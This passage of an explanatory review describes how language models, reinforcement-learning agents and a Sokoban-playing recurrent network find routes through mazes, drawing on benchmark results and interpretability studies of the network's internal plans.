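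Even when trained on correct traces, the model did not always produce valid ones in the tests. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. Another model, trained on traces with a small scrambled section at the beginning, was about as accurate, although none of its traces passed the check. A trace can therefore contain useful computation without being a valid derivation.

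For mazes, a valid A* trace shows that the text contains a search, since the steps generate cells, compare them and reach the exit, but it doesn't show that the model took its route from that search. In about 8% of the responses from the tree-trained model with correct traces, the trace followed the rules of A* but the model gave a different route. A more direct test would be to alter a trace halfway through and see whether the route changes to match.

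### General language models on text mazes

General language models can attempt a maze without special training if the prompt describes it in text. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested four models from the 2025 generation on 50 mazes of each size. They described each maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters marking walls and open squares. The table gives the percentage of correct paths when the prompt told the model to reason step by step first.

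| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Three of the four models did far better with the list, which gives every connection. With the grid, a model first has to work out which characters are next to each other. The instruction to reason mattered just as much for some models. Without it, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list.

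Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust internal model of space and rely on methods tied to one format. The gap could also arise because the models have trouble reading the grid, even if they search equally well. As further evidence, Li and colleagues note that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote out a full breadth-first search again when a question was repeated. But a model could have a map and still repeat the calculation, and they did not examine the models' internals.

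Their scores probably understate accuracy, especially on larger mazes. They counted a path as correct only if it matched a single stored solution, but some mazes are likely to have several equally short routes. This is because the mazes were generated with percolation at 0.2, which opens about three extra walls in a 5 × 5 maze and 13 in a 9 × 9 maze.

Newer models did much better on a different set of mazes. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on pictures of mazes up to 13 × 13, some of which had no route to the goal. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 96 of 100 correctly with medium reasoning, 92 with low reasoning and 15 with none. Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, answered 31 correctly from pictures and 90 from text grids, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6 to 80 with the same change. For both Claude models, reading the picture was a bigger obstacle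 than finding the route.

Where the reasoning was visible, as with the Claude models, the model first transcribed the picture into rows of text. It then tried a route, found a wall, tried another and compared their lengths. Rodríguez Salgado calls this breadth-first search in prose, although trying one route after another is closer to depth-first search. Sonnet 4.6 did the same even when told not to. The large gain from reasoning shows that the extra tokens help, but it does not prove that the models choose a route the way the text describes, because swapped traces also helped the small models in the maze-trace experiments.

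GPT-5.5 answered correctly on only four of ten 20 × 20 mazes, and three of those four had no route. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to routes too long to search within the token limit. That fits two of the six failures, where the model ran out of tokens. In three others, it gave the right length but a path that was not in the answer key. The key stored at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of these answers may have been correct.

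The October test by Davis and colleagues on Maze-Hard showed that the models of autumn 2026 still had difficulty with longer routes. The shortest route in Maze-Hard is more than twice as long as the longest in the 20 × 20 set, which had 42 steps.

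## Stored values compared with search at decision time

An agent with enough experience in one maze can store how good each move is and look up these values instead of searching for a route. Lookup is much faster, but the values hold only for the layout in which the agent learned them. An agent that searches before each move can take a new wall into account immediately. Experiments only partly support the resulting prediction that agents with built-in search do better in new mazes, mainly because many search procedures themselves rely on learned values.

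### Three ways to choose a move

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a cell is the reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit and γ = 0.9, a cell two steps from the exit has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, provided the agent takes the shortest route.

The simplest method is to store a value for every move in every cell and always make the move with the highest value. *Q-learning*, the standard way to learn these values, corrects the value of a move each time the agent makes it:

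```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R(s') + γ · max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

s, a     the current cell and the move
s'       the cell that the move leads to
R(s')    the reward in that cell
α        the learning rate, or share of the error to correct
```

The agent keeps no record of which cells connect. It stores only how well each move has turned out.

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores something in between a value and a map. For every pair of cells, it records how often the agent can expect to visit one after starting from the other, with later visits discounted. These numbers form a matrix M:

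```
M = I + γT + γ²T² + ... = (I − γT)⁻¹
V = M R
```

T holds the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell in one step, and R lists the reward in each cell. The identity matrix I counts the starting cell as one visit. Multiplying M by R adds up the rewards in the cells the agent expects to visit, which gives the value V of each cell. The agent then moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

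M depends on the agent's policy, since T describes where the agent actually goes. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* uses a random walk for T, so M does not depend on any goal. An agent can also learn M without knowing T, by correcting one row after each move, much as Q-learning corrects one value.

The remaining method is to store a model of the maze and search it before each move, for example with A*. This takes more computation per decision but lets the agent answer any question about routes. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between these methods as a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. With stored predictions, the agent can answer only the questions whose answers it worked out in advance.

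### Adding a wall to a five-cell maze

The following maze has its start at A and its exit at E:

```
A---B---C
    |   |
    E---D
```

The shortest route is A, B, E. From C, the routes through B and D are equally short, and in this example the agent goes through D. Now someone adds a wall between B and E:

```
A---B---C
        |
    E---D
```

The only route is now A, B, C, D, E. With γ = 0.9, these are the quantities that change:

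| Stored quantity | Before the wall | Correct after the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the model | A–B, B–C, B–E, C–D, D–E | The same without B–E |
| Value of moving from A to B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Value of moving from B to A | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Value of moving from C to B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Row A of M (visits to A, B, C, D, E) | 1, 0.90, 0, 0, 0.81 | 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 |
| Row B of M | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.90 | 0, 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 |

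The wall changes a single link in the model, but it makes two rows of M and three of the seven remaining action values wrong. Carvalho and colleagues explain more generally that models transfer better because blocking a route changes a model locally, while a stored value depends on everything that comes after it.

Suppose each agent starts at A, sees the wall when it reaches B, and corrects its errors in full (α = 1). The searching agent deletes the link from B to E, searches again and goes straight to the exit through C and D.

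For the agent with stored action values, moving from B to A and moving from B to C are tied at 0.81, because the value of going back to A is still based on the passage being open, although the wall has closed it. If the agent turns back, it corrects that value and goes to C the next time. The values at C are tied for the same reason, so the agent makes up to two wrong turns before it reaches the exit.

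The agent with the successor representation has the same tie at B. But once it moves to C, it copies the correct visits to D and E from row C into row B. This lowers the value of B to 0.73 and prevents a tie at C, so the agent makes at most one wrong turn. Row A stays wrong until the agent's next trip.

These differences are small because the maze is small. If the detour were longer, returning to A would start with a higher stored value than taking the detour. An agent with a low learning rate could then go back and forth many times before its corrected values favoured the detour.

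The successor representation is more useful when the exit moves and the walls stay the same. If the exit moves from E to D in the original maze, every action value still leads towards E. M remains valid for the old policy, and only R changes. At B, the neighbour C now has a value of 0.90 while A and E have 0, so the agent goes to C and then to D without relearning anything. This works only because the agent had already learned that D comes after C. If the agent's usual routes never reach a cell, its entries in M are zero, and an exit there would not change the agent's values along those routes.

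### Humans and rats in 25 changed mazes

*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these methods best describes how rats and people find their way after a maze changes. The maze was a 10 × 10 grid of removable floor sections with a hidden goal. Nine rats walked through a real version and 18 people through a virtual one, where fog hid everything beyond the neighbouring sections. After learning to reach the goal on the complete grid, both groups were tested on the same 25 configurations, each with different sections missing. They had ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each configuration, from different starting points.

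Three simulated agents did the same task. One used Q-learning, one used the successor representation, and one kept a map of the sections it had found and searched that map with A*. All three began with the best policy for the complete grid.

The searching agent reached the goal most often and the Q-learning agent least often. When the route to the goal led away from it or around an obstacle, the Q-learning agent tended to stay in the same area and often failed. The successor agent made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials.

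To compare the agents with humans and rats, de Cothi and colleagues led each agent along the path that a person or rat had taken and calculated how probable each move was according to the agent's values. The successor representation gave the best match in 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials, and it also produced the most similar routes overall. In the first five trials of a new configuration, however, people's routes were closer to those of the searching agent. The researchers suggest that people may plan at first and then rely on stored predictions, which take less effort.

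The result ranks only three methods, so another explanation could fit better still. The agents also had an easier task in one respect, because they always received their exact position. The searching agent's overall performance was closest to that of the humans, but the successor representation predicted their individual choices better, so judging by success rates alone would have led to a different method. De Cothi and colleagues could tell the two apart because their maze allowed many routes, including wrong ones.

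### Successor representations across many layouts

A table of values with one row per cell works for only one maze. Pascanu, Li and colleagues show a related limit of stored values in *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017). In their mazes, the goal moved between episodes, so one table entry had to serve situations that called for different moves. Before acting, their agent adjusted its stored values by trying out moves in a perfect model of the maze. A network decided when to try another move and when to act.

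Networks can also replace the table. In a *forward-backward representation*, one network encodes the current position and move, another a possible future position, and the product of their outputs estimates how often the agent will visit that future position. After training, an experimenter can specify a new goal and get a policy for it without further learning.

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that this method fails when the training data come from several layouts that the network cannot tell apart. In their grid, walls and doors changed position between episodes, so the nearest open door to a given cell could be on the left in one layout and on the right in another. The network averaged the expected visits over all the layouts, and the resulting policy performed poorly in every layout, including those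 it was trained on.

Their remedy was to give the network information about the current layout. A transformer reads a short record of exploratory moves in the maze and summarises where movement is possible, and the forward network takes this summary as an extra input. In tests where the layout or other conditions, such as wind, changed, this gave up to twice the reward of earlier methods, and the improvement extended to conditions absent from training. The stored predictions could carry over to a new layout only once they depended on the layout. The agent also needs some experience of the new maze before it can produce the summary.

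### How MuZero searches

MuZero has three learned parts: an encoder turns what the agent observes into an internal state, a dynamics network predicts the next state and reward for a given move, and a prediction network estimates the value of a state and the probability of each move there. Its built-in search, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, puts these parts together. To choose a move, MuZero repeats the following steps, called a *simulation*:

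1. Start from the current state and follow the most promising moves through the tree until reaching a move that the search has not tried.
2. Predict the state after that move and add it to the tree.
3. Estimate the value of the new state.
4. Pass this estimate back along the path and update the average value of each move on it.

In the first step, the search picks the move with the highest score:

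```
score = Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Q          average value found after this move so far
P          probability of the move according to the learned policy
N          number of times the search has tried the move
N_total    number of times it has tried any move from this state
c          a factor close to 1.25 in small searches
```

The second term directs the search to moves that have high probability under the policy and that the search has tried less often. After the last simulation, the agent favours the move that the search tried most. Training then adjusts the policy to match the search results, so the policy gradually learns to make some of the choices that previously required search.

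*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examined how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, and Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman. Agents that searched during training but acted from the policy alone in tests reached a median of 90.3% of full MuZero's score, and 96.8% in Minipacman. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%.

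Search was therefore most useful as background planning. It helped produce a good policy, which the agent could then follow mostly without searching. Two exceptions were Go, where agents tested without search reached only 55.5% of the full score, and a task that involves swinging up a double pendulum, where they reached only 32.6%.

### Search in new Minipacman mazes

In those comparisons, the test mazes came from the same unlimited supply as the training mazes. To find out whether search helps an agent with less varied experience, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 fixed mazes, then tested them on unseen mazes from the same generator and on the game's hand-designed standard maze. The generator used Prim's algorithm and then removed walls with probability 0.3, so its mazes had many loops.

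With the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations per move. Beyond that, it dropped sharply. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the model, which add up over longer predicted sequences.

Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which predicts the result of every move correctly, helped more, especially after training on few mazes. But performance levelled off well below that of agents trained directly on the kind of maze in the test. At 3,125 simulations, even search with the simulator began to do worse. The number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in score as the amount of search did.

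In Minipacman, the agent has to collect rewards and avoid ghosts rather than find an exit. The ghosts move partly at random, so long plans soon go out of date. The results are therefore weaker evidence about mazes where only the agent moves.

### Why unreliable values spoil search

With a perfect simulator, the agent can work out where each sequence of moves leads, but the search usually stops before the end of the game. It then has to rely on the learned value of the last state it reached. Training makes these values accurate mainly for states that the agent's policy reaches. Search also tries moves that the policy would rarely make, and the values of the states those moves lead to can be badly wrong.

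This does more harm than ordinary noise because search compares many estimates and picks the highest. Suppose the right move has a true value of 0.8, which the network estimates correctly. Four other moves have a true value of 0.5, but their estimates can be off by up to 0.4 either way, with all errors equally likely. Each of the four has a 12.5% chance of being estimated above 0.8, so the search picks a wrong move about 41% of the time. With 20 such alternatives, the figure rises to 93%, so more search can make the choice worse.

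Hamrick and colleagues found evidence that learned values are unreliable in unfamiliar states when they gave trained agents a breadth-first search that ignored the policy and chose the move with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse after five steps of this search, enough to try each possible move once, than when it followed its policy without searching. Monte Carlo tree search is less affected because the policy keeps it away from most unfamiliar states. In a new maze, however, many states near the agent are unfamiliar, and the policy may also be wrong.

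Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search does not guarantee generalisation, because it fails when the values and policy guiding it do not carry over. Generalisation may not require search either, since an agent whose values and policy do carry over can often act on them directly. DT-Net, for example, generalises to much larger tree mazes without comparing routes.

A 2021 follow-up, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, qualified the first part of this conclusion by testing MuZero on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. MuZero's model normally learns to predict only rewards, values and moves. Extra training tasks that made the model capture more of the game considerably improved results on new levels, but only with at least 100 training levels, and they made hardly any difference with 10. Search thus became more useful in new levels when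 its model was better, which required varied training data.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

More recent work shows that search can help much more when it doesn't depend on a learned value function. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a network called PLDM to predict the results of actions from recordings of random movement. At test time, PLDM receives a picture of the maze from above and a picture of the goal state, and a program searches for actions that bring the predicted states close to the goal:

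```
z₀ = h(current picture)             encode the current state
zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)                  predict the state after each action
cost = sum of ‖h(goal picture) − zₜ‖ over the planned steps
```

The program tries 500 action sequences with random variations, uses those with a low cost to choose its actions, and plans again after a few steps.

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five model-free methods. On a single fixed maze, all six succeeded in 97 to 100% of attempts. They then trained the methods on 5 to 40 layouts and tested them on unseen ones. PLDM did best and succeeded even after training on only five layouts, while the other methods failed. The other methods' success rates fell further as the test layouts became less like the training layouts.

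This changes the conclusion suggested by Minipacman, where search made little difference in new mazes. PLDM has no learned value function that could be wrong in a new maze. Its dynamics network also applies small filters to a grid that preserves the picture's layout, so it can learn once that walls block movement and apply this anywhere. That design may explain part of PLDM's advantage, since the other methods used different networks. PLDM also needs a goal that can be shown in a picture, which suits reaching a maze exit better than collecting rewards and avoiding ghosts.

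PLDM did worse than every model-free method in a simpler environment with two rooms and plenty of good training data, succeeding 79.6% of the time compared with 86 to 100%. It also took 13.4 seconds per episode there, about 100 times as long as a model-free agent. The mazes with unseen layouts were only 4 × 4 cells, so they left little room for long detours.

Longer routes exposed a weakness in PLDM. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested it on 20 unseen layouts on a 10 × 10 grid, after training on 25 others, and compared the original planner with a two-level version. The two-level version plans a coarse route using a model that predicts the results of whole stretches of movement. The first predicted state on this route becomes a temporary goal, and the original model plans the individual actions to reach it. The table gives success rates by the length of the shortest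 route, in grid steps.

| Method | 5–8 steps | 9–12 steps | 13–16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL (learned action values, no search) | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL (learned policies for subgoals and actions, no search) | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| PLDM, one level | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM, two levels | 100% | 95% | 83% |

According to the paper, both planners did better than the model-free methods on unseen layouts, but the one-level planner was slightly behind HIQL on the longest routes. Prediction errors have more steps in which to build up on these routes, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The distance measure can also mislead the planner, because a route that first leads away from the goal may look worse than one that stops at a nearby wall. Planning in longer stretches reduces the number of predictions to make and alternatives to compare.

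The two model-free methods still reached the goal in 85% and 88% of attempts on short routes in unseen layouts, although neither has a built-in search. Their scores do not show how they found the goal. A network that outputs good values for a new maze might recognise familiar patterns of walls, or it might work out the consequences of different moves internally, as a model-free agent trained on Sokoban appears to do.

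## Plans found inside a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have to examine a model-free agent's activations to find out whether it compares routes internally. They have done this in detail for an agent that plays Sokoban. Its activations contain routes that it extends, revises and usually follows. When researchers edited these routes, the agent often changed its moves to match.

### A maze with movable boxes

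In Sokoban, the agent has to push boxes onto marked targets. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner, for instance, stays there. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares, and the agent receives the whole grid at every step.

Here is a smaller level, in which # is a wall, @ is the agent, 1 and 2 are boxes, and a and b are targets:

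```
#########
#  ######
#@1a  2b#
#  ######
#  ######
#########
```

If the agent moves right, it pushes box 1 onto target a, where the box blocks the corridor. The agent can then never get box 2 onto b, because it cannot push both boxes at once. To solve the level, it has to walk around box 1, push it down, enter the corridor, push box 2 onto b and come back for box 1.

The agent is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) from Guez and colleagues' 2019 study. In the main version, each of three recurrent layers has a memory of 32 numbers for each square of the grid. A layer updates a square's numbers using the 3 × 3 area around it and a summary of the whole grid. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move.

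Like DT-Net, the DRC agent applies a local rule repeatedly, but it outputs moves instead of a drawing. It has no built-in search or model of the game. It learns from rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the collection used in training.

### Better play with more time

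An experimenter can make the agent stand still at the start of a level while its network keeps running. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that six of these *thinking steps* raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Much of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

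The agent also delays on its own, sometimes walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of the walking steps with standing still, but the total time they spent in cycles stayed about the same. Most of the pacing therefore seems to serve as extra computing time.

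These signs suggest planning but do not establish it. DT-Net also needs more iterations for larger mazes, even though it removes dead ends without comparing routes. A complicated heuristic could also need several ticks to combine information from across the grid. The number of thinking steps the DRC agent needed for a level was only weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine, so the agent does not appear to search the way A* does.

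### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush and colleagues used probes to look for two kinds of information about each square:

- Agent moves: whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, in which direction.
- Box pushes: whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction.

The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. In the small level above, the box-push label at the start is "down" for the square with box 1, "up" for the square below it and "right" for the square with box 2. All other squares are labelled "never". Once box 1 has moved down, its old square's label changes to "right", because the agent will later push the box from there onto a. The experimenters can assign these labels only after watching the whole attempt, so a probe that predicts them from the first few steps is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

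The smallest probes receive only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for a square, and larger ones receive the numbers for the surrounding 3 × 3 area. Both are linear, so they can only weight and add these numbers. Baseline probes of the same kinds receive the picture of the level instead. If the baseline probes did as well, the original probes might be computing the answer themselves.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted it would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it predicts that label. The table gives the average F1 score over the five labels, where 1 is perfect.

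| Input to the probe | Agent moves, one square | Agent moves, 3 × 3 | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer of the network | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Picture of the level | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The network contains information about future moves that a linear probe cannot get from the picture. Reading a larger area helps probes on the picture a great deal but hardly improves probes on the network, so the network stores most of its information about a square at that square.

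The agent's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a numbered list of moves. Probes for the agent's action at each of the next ten steps did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they took a whole layer's activations as input. The map fits Bush and colleagues' definition of a plan as a sequence of future actions only loosely, because the arrows do not always show which box the agent will move first.

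### Routes that grow from both ends

To see how the arrows develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The predictions became steadily more accurate in all three layers. This accuracy measures how well the arrows match what the agent does later, so an agent that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well. But these thinking steps also lead to more solved levels, so the plans probably improve.

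In hand-built levels, the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until the two parts met, often for several boxes at once. Some early routes were impossible. In one level, the arrows first led a box into a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, then changed after a few ticks to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In others, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target and later led one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation, which their definition of planning requires. The examples fit this interpretation, but they are a small selection and do not show how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

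A further experiment varied the corridor length in levels like the small one above. If information about the far box has to spread back to the entrance, longer corridors should need more computing time. Without thinking steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long, but it needed three thinking steps to do so with corridors of 14 squares. In the longest corridors, the arrows first showed the hasty push and changed only after a path had grown back from the far end to the entrance.

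### Editing the plan

Probes can find information that a network does not use to choose its moves. The DRC agent, for example, also learns to estimate its future reward. Information about future moves would help with this estimate even if it had no influence on the moves themselves. To test for such an influence, Bush and colleagues changed the activations directly. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, which they added to the 32 numbers for a square:

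```
new activations = old activations + probe weights for the chosen label
```

This makes the probe more likely to give the chosen label for that square. If the agent uses the same information, its behaviour should change accordingly.

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. The agent had to walk to another part of the grid in one set of levels and push a box to a target in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The researchers marked the squares of the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size.

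| Layer | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random weights | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses the information that the probes read. The evidence is strongest for agent routes and for box routes in the third layer. Random weights also worked fairly often, though results varied greatly between the five random sets, perhaps because some happened to disrupt the short route. This makes the result for box routes in the first layer less convincing.

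Making an agent take a longer route is also a fairly undemanding test, since it makes the agent's behaviour worse. Bush and colleagues therefore tried to improve its behaviour in 200 corridor levels that it never solved without thinking steps. In some tests, they added only an arrow for the agent's own step into the corridor. With this arrow in the second layer, the agent solved many of the levels, which means that it first moved the nearby box out of the way, although the arrow did not specify where the box should go. This suggests that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan, which is better evidence of evaluation than a changed route alone.

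### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues also applied their probes to levels that differ in kind from the training levels:

- In levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, the arrows still connected boxes to targets.
- In levels without an agent, which no move can change, the network still formed routes for the boxes, although in some cases the arrows disappeared again later.
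- When a new wall blocked a planned route after the first step, the arrows changed to a different route within the next few steps.
- When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five levels shown. In the other two, the network kept the longer route.

Unlike the Q-learning agent in the five-cell maze, the DRC agent adjusted to new walls without further training, as one would expect if it works out its route during play. Its failures after a wall was removed suggest that the network may stop looking for alternatives once it has a complete route. These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often the agent succeeds on such levels.

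In the experiment closest to ordinary mazes, reported in an appendix, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on 13 × 13 mazes in Mini PacMan, a version of the game that Hamrick and colleagues had used. The probe for all future agent moves found little. After trying other labels, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted squares usually formed a connected path, often towards a power pill or a ghost the agent could eat.

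The researchers did not intervene on the network in Mini PacMan, so it is unknown whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves. They also arrived at the 16-step label after several attempts, and the scores were lower than in Sokoban, possibly in part because ghosts make long plans less reliable. The Sokoban levels with two walking routes are better evidence for plain maze solving, because the agent had to choose a way around a loop and the researchers could change its choice.

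### Interventions in difficult levels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a separately trained DRC agent and tested its plans on difficult levels from the standard collection rather than hand-built ones. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The plans also help explain the agent's pacing. At the start of a cycle, the plan matched the agent's later moves less well than at comparable times outside cycles, and then improved about 60% faster per step.

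They tried to change one planned direction at the current position of the agent or a box. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent acted on the change. In the last column, an attempt counts as successful if at least one alternative direction worked.

| Information changed | F1 score of the probe | Average success | Success with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
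| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was about as accurate as the one for the agent's direction, but changing either piece of information rarely changed the agent's behaviour. A reasonably accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the information. The box directions influenced behaviour much more. Many of the failed attempts to change behaviour would have put a box where the agent could no longer get it to a target, so the network seems to use other information to reject such moves.

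The result for the agent's own direction looks very different from Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, but the tests are not equivalent. Bush and colleagues changed a whole stretch of the short route, repeated the change at every step and used levels with two obvious alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square, and the unchanged squares still contained the old plan. The agent's direction also matters mainly when the agent is not pushing a box, and many of the tested moves may have been pushes.

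The researchers concluded that the agent has a plan and uses it, but they doubted that it searches. They found no sign that it scored several plans and picked the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. A later study of the network's weights provided clearer evidence.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show that the plan is visible without probes. Each of the three layers keeps 32 numbers for each square, which can be viewed as 32 grids, or *channels*, for a total of 96. In many channels, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in a particular direction. Others indicate the direction of the agent's own moves, and some combine several directions. The researchers call these *path channels* and count 59 of them.

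Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%.

Editing path channels changed the agent's action as intended more often than editing with the earlier probes. The success rate was 86.3% for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes. The probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect the moves. Editing channels that hold only the next action succeeded even more often, up to 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because any agent needs some representation of its next action.

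Short-term path channels represent roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels represent later ones, so the network can store two pushes for the same square. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down from it, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is complete. The activation for the second push then passes to a short-term channel.

### How the network extends and drops routes

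The filters that connect the path channels show how routes form:

1. The network activates the first squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Extension filters pass the activation to the next square in the same direction. Some work forward from boxes and others backward from targets.
3. Weaker filters start a turn by passing activation to a channel for another direction.
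4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops a route from continuing through them.
5. If a route has reached a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another branch can take over.
6. Where short-term routes in different directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest is left.

In a simplified straight corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the first three rounds would look like this. An arrow means a box on that square should move right.

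```
square             1    2    3    4    5    6
                  box                     target
start              >                   >
one extension      >    >         >    >
two extensions     >    >    >    >    >
```

The two parts meet after two extensions, while a route that grew only from the box would need four. The real network can extend routes several times per move because it runs through all its layers three times.

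Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network drops routes in a 20 × 20 level. The route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ended at another wall. Negative activation then spread back along this branch, and the network found the correct route from the junction. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew its route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change prevented the expected weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activation in short-term channels also has other functions, which makes the lower figure less surprising.

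The researchers also removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes then stayed active, whereas the network normally settled on one. This is direct evidence that routes compete, which the 2024 study had not found.

### Similarities to classical search

Taufeeque and colleagues compare parts of the network with the usual parts of a search algorithm. The path channels represent possible moves, and the extension filters encode which square a box reaches after each push. The strength of an activation helps determine which route the network keeps. The network has therefore learned parts of a model of the game, although its designers did not provide one.

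The way the DRC network drops routes also resembles dead-end filling. But the network first extends a route and can then replace that route with another, so it comes much closer to planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

Unlike A*, the network keeps no list of positions to examine and does not seem to calculate the length of each route. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory. The left route would be 13 squares long when complete and the right one seven, but each was missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the left route was missing three squares instead, it chose the shorter one. It seems to prefer the route that is completed first, which normally favours short routes because they need fewer extensions. Unlike breadth-first search, this does not guarantee a shortest path, because stronger activations and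 differences between the filters also affect the choice.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents with internal planning and a learned value function exist, and hence that agentic mesa-optimizers do too. Whether this network counts as one depends on how explicit the objective has to be. The network extends routes towards targets and drops those that fail, which is a kind of search for a specific result. But it prefers short routes because of how it extends them, not because it scores their length, even though training penalised every step. It is a narrow optimizer at most, since its search applies only to boxes and targets on a grid.

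The explanation is also incomplete. It covers the route of a single box in more detail than the coordination of several boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change which plan the network chooses.

### Larger grids and other networks

The final part of the DRC network accepts only the grid size used in training, but its recurrent layers work on any size. For their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part with small probes that read out the next action. Without retraining, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 published puzzles that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, including the outer walls. It also solved only 221 of 486 puzzles no larger than the training levels, so many of these smaller puzzles were hard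 for reasons other than size.

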